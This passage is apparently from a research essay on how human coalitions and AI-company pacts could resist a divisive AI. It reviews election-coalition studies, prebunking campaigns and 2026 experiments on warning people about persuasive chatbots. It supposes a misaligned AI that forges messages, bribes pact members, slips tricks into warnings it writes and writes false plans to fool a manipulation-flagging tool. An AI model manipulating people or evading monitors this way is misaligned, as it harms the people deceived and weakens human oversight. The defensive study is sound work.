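| Muharrem İnce (withdrew before the vote) | 0.4% | – |

Erdoğan's alliance also kept its majority in parliament, with 323 of the 600 seats. His share of the runoff vote was almost the same as in 2018, when the opposition had run several candidates against him and the economy was in better shape.

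The Kurdish wedge does not appear to have caused a large net loss of the alliance's own voters between the two ballots cast on 14 May. The six parties won about 35 percent of the parliamentary vote, and the HDP's supporters and their left-wing allies won between 10 and 11 percent. Their combined share was slightly more than the 44.9 percent Kılıçdaroğlu won in the presidential vote. Some Good Party voters may still have refused to vote for him while other people took their place, and the totals do not show whether anyone had abandoned the opposition on both ballots. The wedge may have done more to stop new voters from joining the opposition than to drive away existing supporters.

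Before the runoff, Oğan, a nationalist, endorsed Erdoğan. To win nationalist votes, Kılıçdaroğlu signed a separate protocol with Ümit Özdağ, the leader of a far-right anti-migrant party. Under the protocol, the state could keep replacing mayors with proven links to terrorism, which was hard to reconcile with the joint programme's promise to end such replacements. The HDP objected but kept supporting Kılıçdaroğlu. Turnout then fell in several mainly Kurdish provinces, though it also fell in the rest of the country.

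Other things hurt the opposition. Erdoğan had far more television time and raised wages and public spending before the vote, and Kılıçdaroğlu was a weak candidate. The result doesn't show that the programme was useless, since nobody can say how the six parties would have done without it.

### Whether unity wins elections

The best-known evidence for coalitions comes from Howard and Roessler (2006), in *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*. They used a statistical comparison of countries and a case study of Kenya to examine why some unfair elections lead to a noticeably less authoritarian government. They found that the opposition's decision to form a coalition was especially important. Their sample must have been a little over 50 elections, because Wahman (2012), in *Uniting Against Autocrats*, describes his own sample of 251 as almost five times as large.

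Kenya suited their argument well. The opposition's share of the presidential vote in 2002 was about the same as in 1992 and 1997, when Moi won with roughly 36 and 40 percent against several opponents. The main difference was that the opposition had one candidate in 2002.

More recent figures also favour full coalitions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) looked at elections over roughly a decade and found that oppositions won 50 percent of the time when they formed a full coalition, 13 percent when they formed a partial one and 23 percent when they formed none. Partial coalitions may have done worse than none because the parties that form them differ in other ways, or because a partial coalition can leave out the group whose votes it needs.

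In *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election*, Wahman (2012) challenges Howard and Roessler on two points, using 251 elections from 86 countries between 1973 and 2004. He finds that coalitions make an opposition victory more likely, but that the gain in democracy is short-lived and closely tied to opposition wins. A country's democracy ratings tend to rise when power changes hands, but new governments do not clearly behave more democratically afterwards than re-elected ones, because the unfair rules they once opposed now help them. One of his main examples is Kenya's new government, whose coalition had collapsed by 2005.

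In *Offices and policies*, Wahman (2011) studied 111 elections and found that opposition coalitions were more likely where conditions already favoured the opposition and where its parties had policies distinct from the government's. Coalitions may therefore succeed more often partly because they tend to form against weaker governments.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that weak governments lose 60 percent of elections and strong ones lose 10 percent, whether or not the opposition forms a coalition. Suppose also that there are 100 elections under each kind of government, and that oppositions form coalitions in 50 of those under weak governments but in only 10 of those under strong ones. Coalitions would then win 31 of their 60 elections (52 percent), and divided oppositions would win 39 of their 140 (28 percent). Coalitions would look almost twice as successful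 even though they had no effect on the results.

Wahman doesn't claim that the whole effect is an illusion of this kind. But the benefits of uniting seem to vary a lot from place to place. *Do electoral coalitions facilitate democratic consolidation in Africa?* examined the opposition coalitions formed in Africa's electoral democracies since 2000 and found that they rarely defeated the incumbent.

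The voting rules explain some of the difference between Kenya and Turkey. Moi could win with 36 percent of the vote because his opponents split the rest, so uniting them was enough to beat his party. A Turkish president needs more than half the vote, if necessary in a runoff, so Erdoğan could not win just because the opposition was divided. To beat him, the six parties had to win over people who had supported him. An AI too weak to overcome humans acting together would be in Moi's position, and a pact could defeat it if the pact held. Against an AI strong enough to defeat all humans combined, unity would help only if it also made the humans stronger, for instance by letting them pool their computing power.

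### Hungary's united list

Hungary's opposition avoided the mistake of choosing its candidate for prime minister late. Six parties, ranging from the left to the formerly far-right Jobbik, held a joint primary in 2021. Voters chose Péter Márki-Zay, a conservative mayor, about six months before the April 2022 election. The parties then ran one joint candidate in every district and a single national list.

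They still lost heavily. The list won about 34 percent, against 54 percent for Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party. The same parties had won about 46 percent between them when they ran separately in 2018. Their leaders stayed together, but many of Jobbik's former voters apparently did not follow them into an alliance with the left. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also began weeks before the vote, and the government claimed that the opposition would drag Hungary into the war.

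In *Coordinating Against Auctocracy*, Igdir compares Hungary in 2022 and Turkey in 2023 with Poland in 2023, where the opposition won. She describes the Hungarian alliance as fragile and the Turkish one as broad but unstable, and credits Poland's parties with coordinating effectively. The Polish parties ran on three separate lists for the lower house but made clear that they intended to govern together, so a conservative who disliked the left could vote against the government without voting for a left-wing candidate. Running separately did them fairly little harm under Poland's proportional voting system, whereas it put parties at a disadvantage in Hungary's many single-member districts.

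An AI pact could borrow from the Polish approach. Companies or states whose publics distrust each other might promise the same specific actions, such as refusing to shelter an escaped AI, without presenting themselves as a single bloc. Each government could then defend the promise to its own voters in its own terms.

### The cost of coming close

In *When you come at the king*, Samet (2024) argues that a coalition that nearly wins can leave its members worse off than before. A strong result frightens the government, but if the government survives, it still has the police and the courts. Samet's cross-national comparison links unusually strong opposition results that fall short of winning power to more authoritarian rule afterwards.

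Turkey partly fits this pattern. The alliance broke up after its defeat, and the Good Party ran alone in the local elections of March 2024. The CHP nevertheless won the most votes nationwide, ahead of Erdoğan's party, and İmamoğlu kept Istanbul with votes from many people whose parties had run candidates against him. A year later the authorities jailed him on corruption charges, which he denies, just as the CHP was about to choose him as its next presidential candidate. They may have been reacting more to the opposition's win in 2024 than to its narrow loss in 2023.

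## Prebunking campaigns against divisive claims

The Turkish opposition's agreements committed six party leaders, but not the nationalist voters who saw Erdoğan's doctored video. Campaigners use prebunking to reach such voters before a divider does. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people. Researchers have therefore been able to test this defence at scale, but they have mostly tested whether viewers can recognise a trick rather than whether they would stand by an ally.

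### From McGuire's experiments to short videos

In the early 1960s the American social psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that people had never heard anyone question, such as the belief that you should brush your teeth after every meal. People defended these beliefs poorly because they had never needed to. McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis gave some students extra arguments for such a belief. Other students read a few arguments against it, each with a refutation. When the students later read an attack on the belief, it weakened less in the second group. Their belief also held up fairly well against arguments they had not seen before.

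The warning in a prebunking message makes people want to defend themselves, and the refuted example gives them practice doing so. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), calls the first mechanism motivational threat and the second refutational pre-emption.

Campaigners now fit a warning and an example of manipulation into a video of a minute or less. A video about scapegoating might first warn viewers that somebody will try to manipulate them. It might then show a cartoon village blaming its only newcomer for a bad harvest, and explain that the harvest failed because of the weather.

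McGuire tested inoculation on beliefs that nobody disputed, whereas most people have already heard the arguments over a wedge issue and many have taken a side. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that inoculation can also help people who have already seen a misleading claim. But inoculation then has to change a belief as well as protect one, which is probably harder.

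### One claim or a whole technique

Campaigners can prepare people for a particular claim or teach them to recognise a technique used in many claims. Much of the early research on misinformation took the first approach. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* summarises an experiment in which researchers told people that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Inoculating people against the claim that scientists disagree largely preserved the effect of this message when they then met that claim, among both Democrats and Republicans.

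In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and three other researchers tested videos that taught viewers to recognise five manipulation techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating, and attacks on a person's character. The videos used fictional and humorous examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*, so that viewers would not think their own party was being attacked. Viewers who saw the videos as YouTube advertisements were about 5 to 10 percent better at naming the technique in a quiz given within a day.

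A warning about a specific claim can give people the facts, but somebody has to predict the claim. A lesson about a technique also covers claims that nobody predicted, though viewers have to notice the technique themselves. This broader coverage may help against an AI, since nobody knows what it would say. But a forged message in which one company's engineer writes "we release on Friday" uses none of the five techniques, so the company that receives it would get more help from a specific warning that such forgeries may come, along with the name of a person to call.

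### The campaign about Ukrainian refugees

In the first eight months after Russia's invasion in February 2022, nearly 8 million Ukrainians took refuge elsewhere in Europe. Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies threats to open societies, expected propagandists to use the refugees to divide the countries supporting Ukraine. In Germany in 2016, Russian state media and officials had already spread a false story that Arab migrants had raped a 13-year-old girl.

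Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe* reports that its staff spoke to experts from more than a dozen organisations in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, and chose to counter the claims that refugees were to blame for the rising cost of living and that they were violent. Jigsaw then made six videos, two for each country, which named these claims and taught viewers to spot scapegoating and fearmongering.

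Jigsaw launched its campaign about six months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Inayatullah (2022) reported on 24 August, in *Google to combat misinfo on Ukrainian refugees*, that it would begin the following week. By Jigsaw's account, both claims it targeted had already started appearing online. So although the issue was obviously divisive and Jigsaw had Google's resources, the campaign reached some people after the claims did.

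The videos ran on YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. Klepper (2023), in *This is a good news story*, counts 38 million views, though one person could account for several of them. Cybersecurity Help's *Google’s prebunking study shows a rise in users capable of spotting disinformation* reports that the videos reached 80 percent of Facebook users in Czechia, 69 percent in Slovakia and 62 percent in Poland.

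In Jigsaw's surveys, people who had watched one of the campaign's videos were more likely than others to identify the misleading techniques and less likely to spread false claims. According to Cybersecurity Help's summary, the share who could identify false claims rose by 8 percent after they watched a video. If the share started at 50 percent, for example, that could mean it rose to 58 percent or only to 54.

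The results also varied between countries, videos and survey questions. Klepper reports that the effect was largest in Poland and that there was "little to no discernible effect" in Slovakia. One possible reason is that the Slovak videos were dubbed rather than made for Slovak viewers. If so, a coalition of countries could not protect all its members by translating one good video.

None of these results measures what viewers thought of refugees or whether they still wanted their government to help Ukraine. In September 2023 the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end Slovakia's military aid to Ukraine, won the country's election. There is no evidence that this was connected to the videos' weak result, but a divider would care much more about such an election than about viewers' survey scores.

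Some divisive messages contain nothing false to refute. According to a document on the Polish government's website, Russia exploits the memory of the Volhynia massacre, in which Ukrainian nationalists murdered ethnic Poles during the Second World War. The massacre happened, so a prebunking video could only explain who is bringing it up now and why.

### How much viewers learn outside the laboratory

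Moonshot, an organisation that works against online harms, has run several of these campaigns with Google. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* compares how much better viewers became at recalling a technique and spotting it in a headline:

| Campaign | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Ukraine | 8.7% |
| Germany, 2023 | 5.4% |
| Indonesia, 2023 | 1.8% |
| Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and Poland, 2024 | 1.5% |

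Moonshot is reporting on its own work. The best Ukrainian video, about fake grassroots movements, had an effect of 17.8 percent, perhaps because people at war have a good reason to pay attention.

Even a 1.5 percent improvement can be worthwhile across a whole electorate. The 2024 campaign reached more than 120 million YouTube users, so if the survey was representative and the figure means percentage points, about 1.8 million more people could spot the techniques. But a pact among five AI companies depends on a few particular executives recognising the trick, and a 1.5 percent improvement would hardly change the chance that they do.

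Van der Linden's team reported a much larger effect on Instagram in January 2026. They showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video's example was an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, the researchers asked users to identify the manipulation in a made-up headline from two possible answers. They collected 403 answers from users who had watched the video and 403 from a control group.

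Of those who had watched the video, 59.6 percent answered correctly, compared with 38.2 percent of the control group, a gain of 21 percentage points. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the viewers did only about 10 points better than chance. The control group did worse than chance, probably because something about the question led people to the wrong answer.

The two groups may also have differed in how attentive they were. The treated users had watched at least half of the video, and the researchers could not fully randomise the groups. They had to target about four times as many people in the control group to get the same number of answers, which suggests that the treated users were keener to respond. The video may well have helped, but some of the 21 points could come from this difference in keenness.

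### Discernment and general distrust

The main criticism of prebunking is that it may teach people to distrust everything. This could look like success in a hypothetical test where somebody reads ten misleading posts and ten honest ones, and flags the posts that seem manipulative.

| | Misleading posts flagged | Honest posts flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 6 | 3 | 3 |
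| After a warning that improves discernment | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| After a warning that only spreads distrust | 8 | 5 | 3 |

A quiz with only misleading posts would give both warnings the same score, because the reader catches eight of the ten either way. The Instagram quiz had this weakness because its only headline was manipulative. Researchers who want to separate the two effects use signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for people such as radar operators. It separately measures how well an operator can tell an aircraft from noise and how readily the operator reports an aircraft.

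In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested three videos that Google had used before the European elections of June 2024. The videos dealt with scapegoating, taking information out of context, and discrediting opponents. The study included 19,735 people aged 45 or over, with a control group that watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Participants then rated posts such as "Local businesses failing because of teens' online shopping addiction!" alongside honest, harmless posts on the same subjects.

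Biddlestone and colleagues report a clear improvement in what they call technique discernment. But they calculate this score as the share of correct answers on manipulative posts minus the share on harmless ones. A person who judged every post correctly would therefore score zero, while one who called every post scapegoating would get the highest possible score.

The separate figures for scapegoating and harmless posts are a better guide. Judging from the spread of answers in the paper, people who watched the 50-second scapegoating video correctly identified the trick in roughly 14 more of every 100 scapegoating posts than the control group did. They also wrongly saw some trick in roughly 8 more of every 100 harmless posts. So the video seems to have improved discernment a little and made people more suspicious.

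The suspicion of harmless posts may partly come from the quiz, which offered the names of other tricks as wrong answers. When participants instead rated how manipulative posts were on a scale from 1 to 7, the video slightly raised their ratings of scapegoating posts and made no clear difference to their ratings of harmless ones. On this scale, the video helped only people with moderate or high tolerance of political opponents. An AI trying to divide people would presumably target those with low tolerance.

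Other research is divided on whether inoculation helps people tell true from false or only makes them more sceptical. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. A 2023 reanalysis of inoculation games by Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham found that players became more sceptical without becoming more discerning. In another trial, inoculation against emotional language improved discernment only when researchers also reminded people to think about accuracy. But a recent signal-detection meta-analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues found that inoculation does improve discernment. Van der Linden, one of its co-authors, and his colleagues on the Instagram study cite it as evidence that inoculation does not make people unduly sceptical of credible content.

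The meta-analysis probably deserves more weight because it is the broader study. But two of its authors, van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, also helped develop the videos, and a similar analysis by researchers with no such connection would be more convincing. An average over many studies could also hide harm from particular warnings. The Carnegie Endowment's 2021 review cited several studies suggesting that people who receive overstated warnings may later reject accurate ones. Companies warned every month that an AI was about to deceive them might react the same way if it never happened.

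Guo and colleagues tried to prevent general distrust by telling people that a claim can use a persuasive technique and still be true. They gave this reminder with a briefing on 13 groups of persuasion strategies, which they had identified in 214,646 fact-checked claims. In an experiment with 749 American adults, some participants received the full briefing and others received part of it, a different prompt or nothing. Each then rated the believability of 7 true and 13 false claims on a scale from 1 to 7.

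The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points on unfamiliar claims but by only 0.04 on familiar ones. Belief in the true claims barely changed under any briefing, which suggests that the briefings did not make people distrust accurate information. The results are less encouraging for wedge issues, which are familiar almost by definition. The briefing might work better against a new accusation about an ally than against an old grievance.

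### Warnings written by an AI

Experts need time to write a good prebunk about a particular claim, and an AI could produce new claims faster than they could respond. Linegar and colleagues therefore had a language model write the warnings. Before the 2024 American election, they recruited 4,293 registered voters and assigned each one of five rumours, such as that voter fraud had changed an election's result. About half read an AI-written article preparing them for their rumour, and the rest read one about office attendance. Everyone then read a persuasive article, written by a person, that endorsed their rumour.

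Belief in the rumour, rated from 0 to 10, rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had not read the warning and fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, among those who had. The warning stopped the article from increasing belief but did little to reduce existing belief. The effect was similar across parties, and smaller but still visible a week later. People who had read the warning also kept slightly more confidence in the national vote count, but that difference was no longer significant after a week.

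Warnings that the model wrote alone worked about as well as those people had helped write. But the model started from an article spreading the rumour and official information about election security. To warn one AI company about a false story concerning another, the model would need a fair idea of the story and a source of facts that both companies trusted. The companies should also be careful about which model they use, because a misaligned one could leave out the trick it planned to use. The voters in this experiment saw only a fixed article, whereas a persuasive chatbot could have answered their doubts.

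### From recognising a trick to acting differently

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, studied how people behaved after an inoculation campaign. In two studies on Twitter, they targeted 967,640 users, most of them followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. They advertised a video about emotional manipulation to half of these users and an unrelated video to the other half. They found no meaningful change in the emotional language of the users' posts or in the reliability of the news sites the users linked to.

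This doesn't show that the video failed, because Twitter's advertising system showed it to so few of the targeted users that only about 7.5 percent could have benefited. Even if the video had cut the sharing of unreliable links by a tenth among people who saw it, the average over the whole group would have fallen by less than 1 percent. The researchers could also get significant effects in opposite directions by choosing different periods to compare, so a striking result from a study of this kind deserves some caution.

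There is even less evidence about votes. Biddlestone and colleagues asked participants whether they had voted in the European elections, but showed them the videos three months after the elections, so they could not test whether the videos changed anyone's vote. Recognising a trick also may not change how a person votes.

The same problem could arise between companies. Suppose two AI companies have agreed to hold back a dangerous system, and one receives a report that the other is about to release it. The company would lose 10 units by waiting if the report is true, and 1 unit by releasing if it is false. It therefore does better to release whenever it puts the chance that the report is true above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A warning about forgeries might improve its judgement and lower its estimate from 30 percent to 20, but it would still release. To change that decision, the other company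 would have to offer much stronger reassurance, such as an inspection, or the pact would have to reduce the loss from waiting.

### Fading and boosters

People gradually forget what a prebunk taught them. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect of the emotional manipulation video faded within 48 hours. The effect of the AI-written articles lasted at least a week. In the Instagram study, the gap between the groups was still 22 points after five months. However, the researchers had probably reached different people the second time, and the users who answered may have been more motivated than those who didn't.

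Part of the difference may come from how much people had to remember. Van der Linden and colleagues report that memory is a leading predictor of how long inoculation lasts. They add that a short lesson about one technique protects against less than a lesson about several, but its effect tends to last longer. This trade-off makes it harder to prepare people for an AI that might combine several techniques.

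Campaigners can repeat the lesson in booster sessions, which may be as simple as a second, shorter video. In the European study, even 20-second versions helped people name the tricks in manipulative posts, although they also led people to see tricks in harmless ones. Boosters may also help because somebody who remembers being warned but has forgotten the details could be easier to fool than somebody who knows they are unprepared. Participants who remembered seeing one of the videos before were the most confident that they could spot manipulation, but generally did worse at it than those who had not seen one. However, few people remembered a video, and those who did may have differed from the others in other ways.

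Boosters are cheap but harder to time. The Instagram advertisement cost $8.25 for every thousand times it appeared, so showing it to 10 million people once a month for a year would cost about $1 million. Campaigners know the date of an election and can run their videos just before it, but an AI could wait until people had forgotten the last warning. Companies in a pact would probably do better to remind executives when they are making a decision, for instance by requiring them to read a short checklist before they act on any report that a partner has defected.

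### Honest dissent

A government or company that teaches people to recognise manipulation can also encourage them to see it in honest criticism. For example, refugees can push up rents in a town with few empty flats. A resident who complains about this may be blaming housing policy rather than the refugees, but neighbours who have just watched a video about scapegoating might dismiss the complaint before hearing it out. An incumbent could do more damage by telling voters before an election that any complaint about the count will be foreign disinformation, and then rigging the count.

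In an article from the University of Cambridge, Roozenbeek says the technique videos "make no claims about what is true" and work for liberals and conservatives alike. This is a good defence of a cartoon about false choices, but a weaker one of the refugee campaign, in which Google chose a contested political subject and decided which claims to present as manipulative. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that a message can be emotional without being fallacious.

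Existing tests leave it largely unclear whether prebunking leads people to dismiss furious but accurate complaints, because the honest posts in those tests were often mild. The harmless examples in the European study included "Economists explain how recessions occur" and a photograph of protesters with the headline "Protests over new laws", which few people would mistake for propaganda.

It may help to remind people that persuasive language does not make a claim false. Guo and colleagues also tested their briefing on language models. When they left out this reminder, one model became less likely to accept true claims and no less likely to accept false ones. They did not detect this problem in people, but the reminder takes only a sentence or two, so there is little reason to omit it.

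In a pact among AI companies, a member that had secretly accepted an AI's offer could use a general warning about forgeries to dismiss leaked evidence against it. The other members could guard against this by agreeing beforehand that any such accusation leads to an inspection, even if the evidence looks forged. They could also test a warning on their own staff before adopting it, using a mix of forgeries and real, angry complaints from whistleblowers, and rewrite it if the staff dismissed the real complaints too.

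## Warnings given before people talk to a persuasive AI

Unlike the fixed article that Linegar and colleagues gave voters, a chatbot can ask people why they hold a view, answer their reason and try another argument if the first fails. In 2026, several research teams tested whether a warning weakens this kind of persuasion.

### How AI compares with skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted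 with an AI about a non-political topic.

All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policies themselves, and each spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Persuader | Number | Average shift in attitude compared with the unrelated chat |
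|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 points |

The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters. The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but they were not significantly more persuasive.

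The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from supplying more information faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and responded in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

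Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up, so a defence that relies on people noticing falsehoods during the conversation looks weak.

Slowing the AI down may be more practical. The limits on length and speed cut its effect by 4.2 points, or a little under a third. Companies in a pact could require that any AI-written case for leaving the pact be a short memo, and have staff check each claim before the executives read it. This would not make the AI harmless, since it could still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

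In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. People may be harder to persuade when more than a pound is at stake.

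When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation with an AI would therefore probably matter much more on the evening before a board votes on a pact than half a year earlier.

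All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. An executive who hears an AI's case against a partner may give more weight to a phone call from a counterpart they have known for years, but nobody has tested this.

### Labelling the AI and disclosing what it wants

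Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion, as reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They recruited 1,500 British adults and used 60 policy issues on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade. They instructed their chatbot to argue for one position with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

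One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal. Intent disclosure means telling people what a chatbot has been told to make them believe or do.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
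|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

The label failed even though nearly 98 percent of the people who saw it remembered it afterwards. It probably failed because it told them nothing new, since at least 98 percent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. The label may still have a small benefit, because the test could only rule out effects larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

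Intent disclosure roughly halved the shift, with an estimated reduction on all 60 issues. People who had seen the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so they weren't simply giving up on the chat. However, everyone had to complete at least two rounds, so the experiment could not measure how many people would refuse to talk to such a chatbot at all.

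All three groups had heard that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, yet the first two still moved about 13 points, so the instructions must have had some further effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot say which part of the instructions mattered. It may have been the order to conceal the goal, which sounds more sinister than a preference for one policy. If so, disclosing only the chatbot's position might work less well.

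*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that anyone could write without seeing a chatbot's instructions. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with a chatbot. In the second, another 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle.

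In the experiments combined, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, give or take about 11 percentage points. However, people without a warning moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the average reduction was only about 2 points, which is about a quarter rather than half. The two results probably differ because the calculations give the experiments different weights, so the 48 percent figure is less precise than its margin of error suggests.

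In the second experiment, some people saw only the general warning, and others also learned which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the version that named the side reduced it by 3.5, a difference far from statistically significant. Both estimates were imprecise, and the effect of the general warning narrowly missed significance. Naming the side could have a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

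Both papers are preprints, and Orchinik and Rand note that theirs has not yet been peer reviewed. Together, the papers suggest that warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them helps, while telling them only that it is an AI does little. The result for the general warning is the more useful one against a misaligned AI, because people can write such a warning without knowing what the AI wants.

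A general warning could also make people dismiss honest advice. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in participants' overall trust in generative AI. But every chatbot in their experiments was meant to persuade, so they could not test whether people who had read the warning would also resist a chatbot that gave a balanced answer.

### A warning that shoppers mostly ignored

People choosing a product may respond differently from people defending a political opinion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would have taken a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

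| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Persuasive chatbot with orders to hide its intent | 40.7% |

The warning told people that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and the labels showed which ones. With both in place, the chatbot's success rate was 5.7 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the drop was real, it was only about a seventh of the 41 points by which the chatbot had beaten chance.

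One possible reason is that participants had no earlier opinion to defend. A sponsored book can still be good, so someone who noticed the label could reasonably choose it anyway. The researchers later revealed which books were sponsored and gave participants a second chance to exchange their book for a dollar. The share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points among those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, including those who had seen the warning.

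This experiment is probably the closest of these to buying off an ally. Its weak result fits the expectation that warnings do little against bribes, although the bribe, a free e-book, was very small.

The chatbot was harder to catch but less effective when it hid its intent. Only about 15 percent of people who talked to this version reported noticing any bias, but its success rate in selling sponsored books fell from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. Warnings might therefore have some indirect value if they force an AI to be more subtle, although the subtle chatbot still sold these books at twice the rate expected by chance.

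### Practising with a chatbot beforehand

People can practise answering an argument they are likely to meet, instead of reading a warning about it. For *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that first appears to hold a misconception and then leads the user to refute it. They analysed the answers of 61 people, who each took three lessons on health and one on protecting nature. Each person practised with the chatbot in one lesson, wrote their own refutations in another, read an essay supporting the truth in a third, and had no preparation in the fourth.

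Each lesson ended with a misleading essay attacking a true belief. On a 15-point scale, people's certainty in the belief then fell by an average of 2.2 points with no preparation, 1.8 after reading, 1.6 after writing and 0.5 after practising with the chatbot.

The full analysis supports the method less strongly than these averages do. A direct comparison between the chatbot and no preparation was statistically significant, but an overall test of the four conditions was not. In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, the chatbot's estimated benefit fell to about 0.3 points and was indistinguishable from zero. The experiment is also weak evidence about resisting a persuasive AI, because the misleading essay came immediately after the practice and, unlike an AI, could not respond to objections.

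The method could still suit a pact better than a public campaign, because only a few people would need the practice. An executive could rehearse with a chatbot that claims a partner has secretly defected, or that offers a private deal in exchange for silence. The executive would then have to decide what evidence to ask for and whom to call before anything was at stake.

Komissarov (2026) argues in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that people need to experience an AI misleading them, because hearing about its failures isn't enough. He draws on inoculation theory and informal observations from his own teaching, and says nobody has yet tested the idea on AI. He also leaves open whether a short exercise would be enough. Orchinik and Rand's results count somewhat against the claim that people need this experience, since a few sentences of warning had an effect without any practice. But they measured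 that effect straight after the conversation, and the effect of practice might last longer.

### Tools that flag manipulation during the chat

A warning given in advance can't identify which replies to distrust. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a tool that marks manipulative replies as they appear. They analysed data from 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice while it secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as taking large risks with their money. About half had the tool. After the chatbot's third reply, the tool warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on it tagged suspect replies, which users could open to see the manipulative phrase and the hidden incentive behind it.

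People without the tool moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 3.3 points for people with it. This 78 percent reduction is larger than the one from either advance warning, though the chatbots and topics differed.

The tool also produced its tags from a plan that no ordinary user could see. The chatbot wrote this plan before each reply, recording the tactic and incentive it had chosen. The researchers had first tried a separate AI that saw only the conversation, but its labels hardly matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. A misaligned AI trying to manipulate people would have no reason to write an honest plan.

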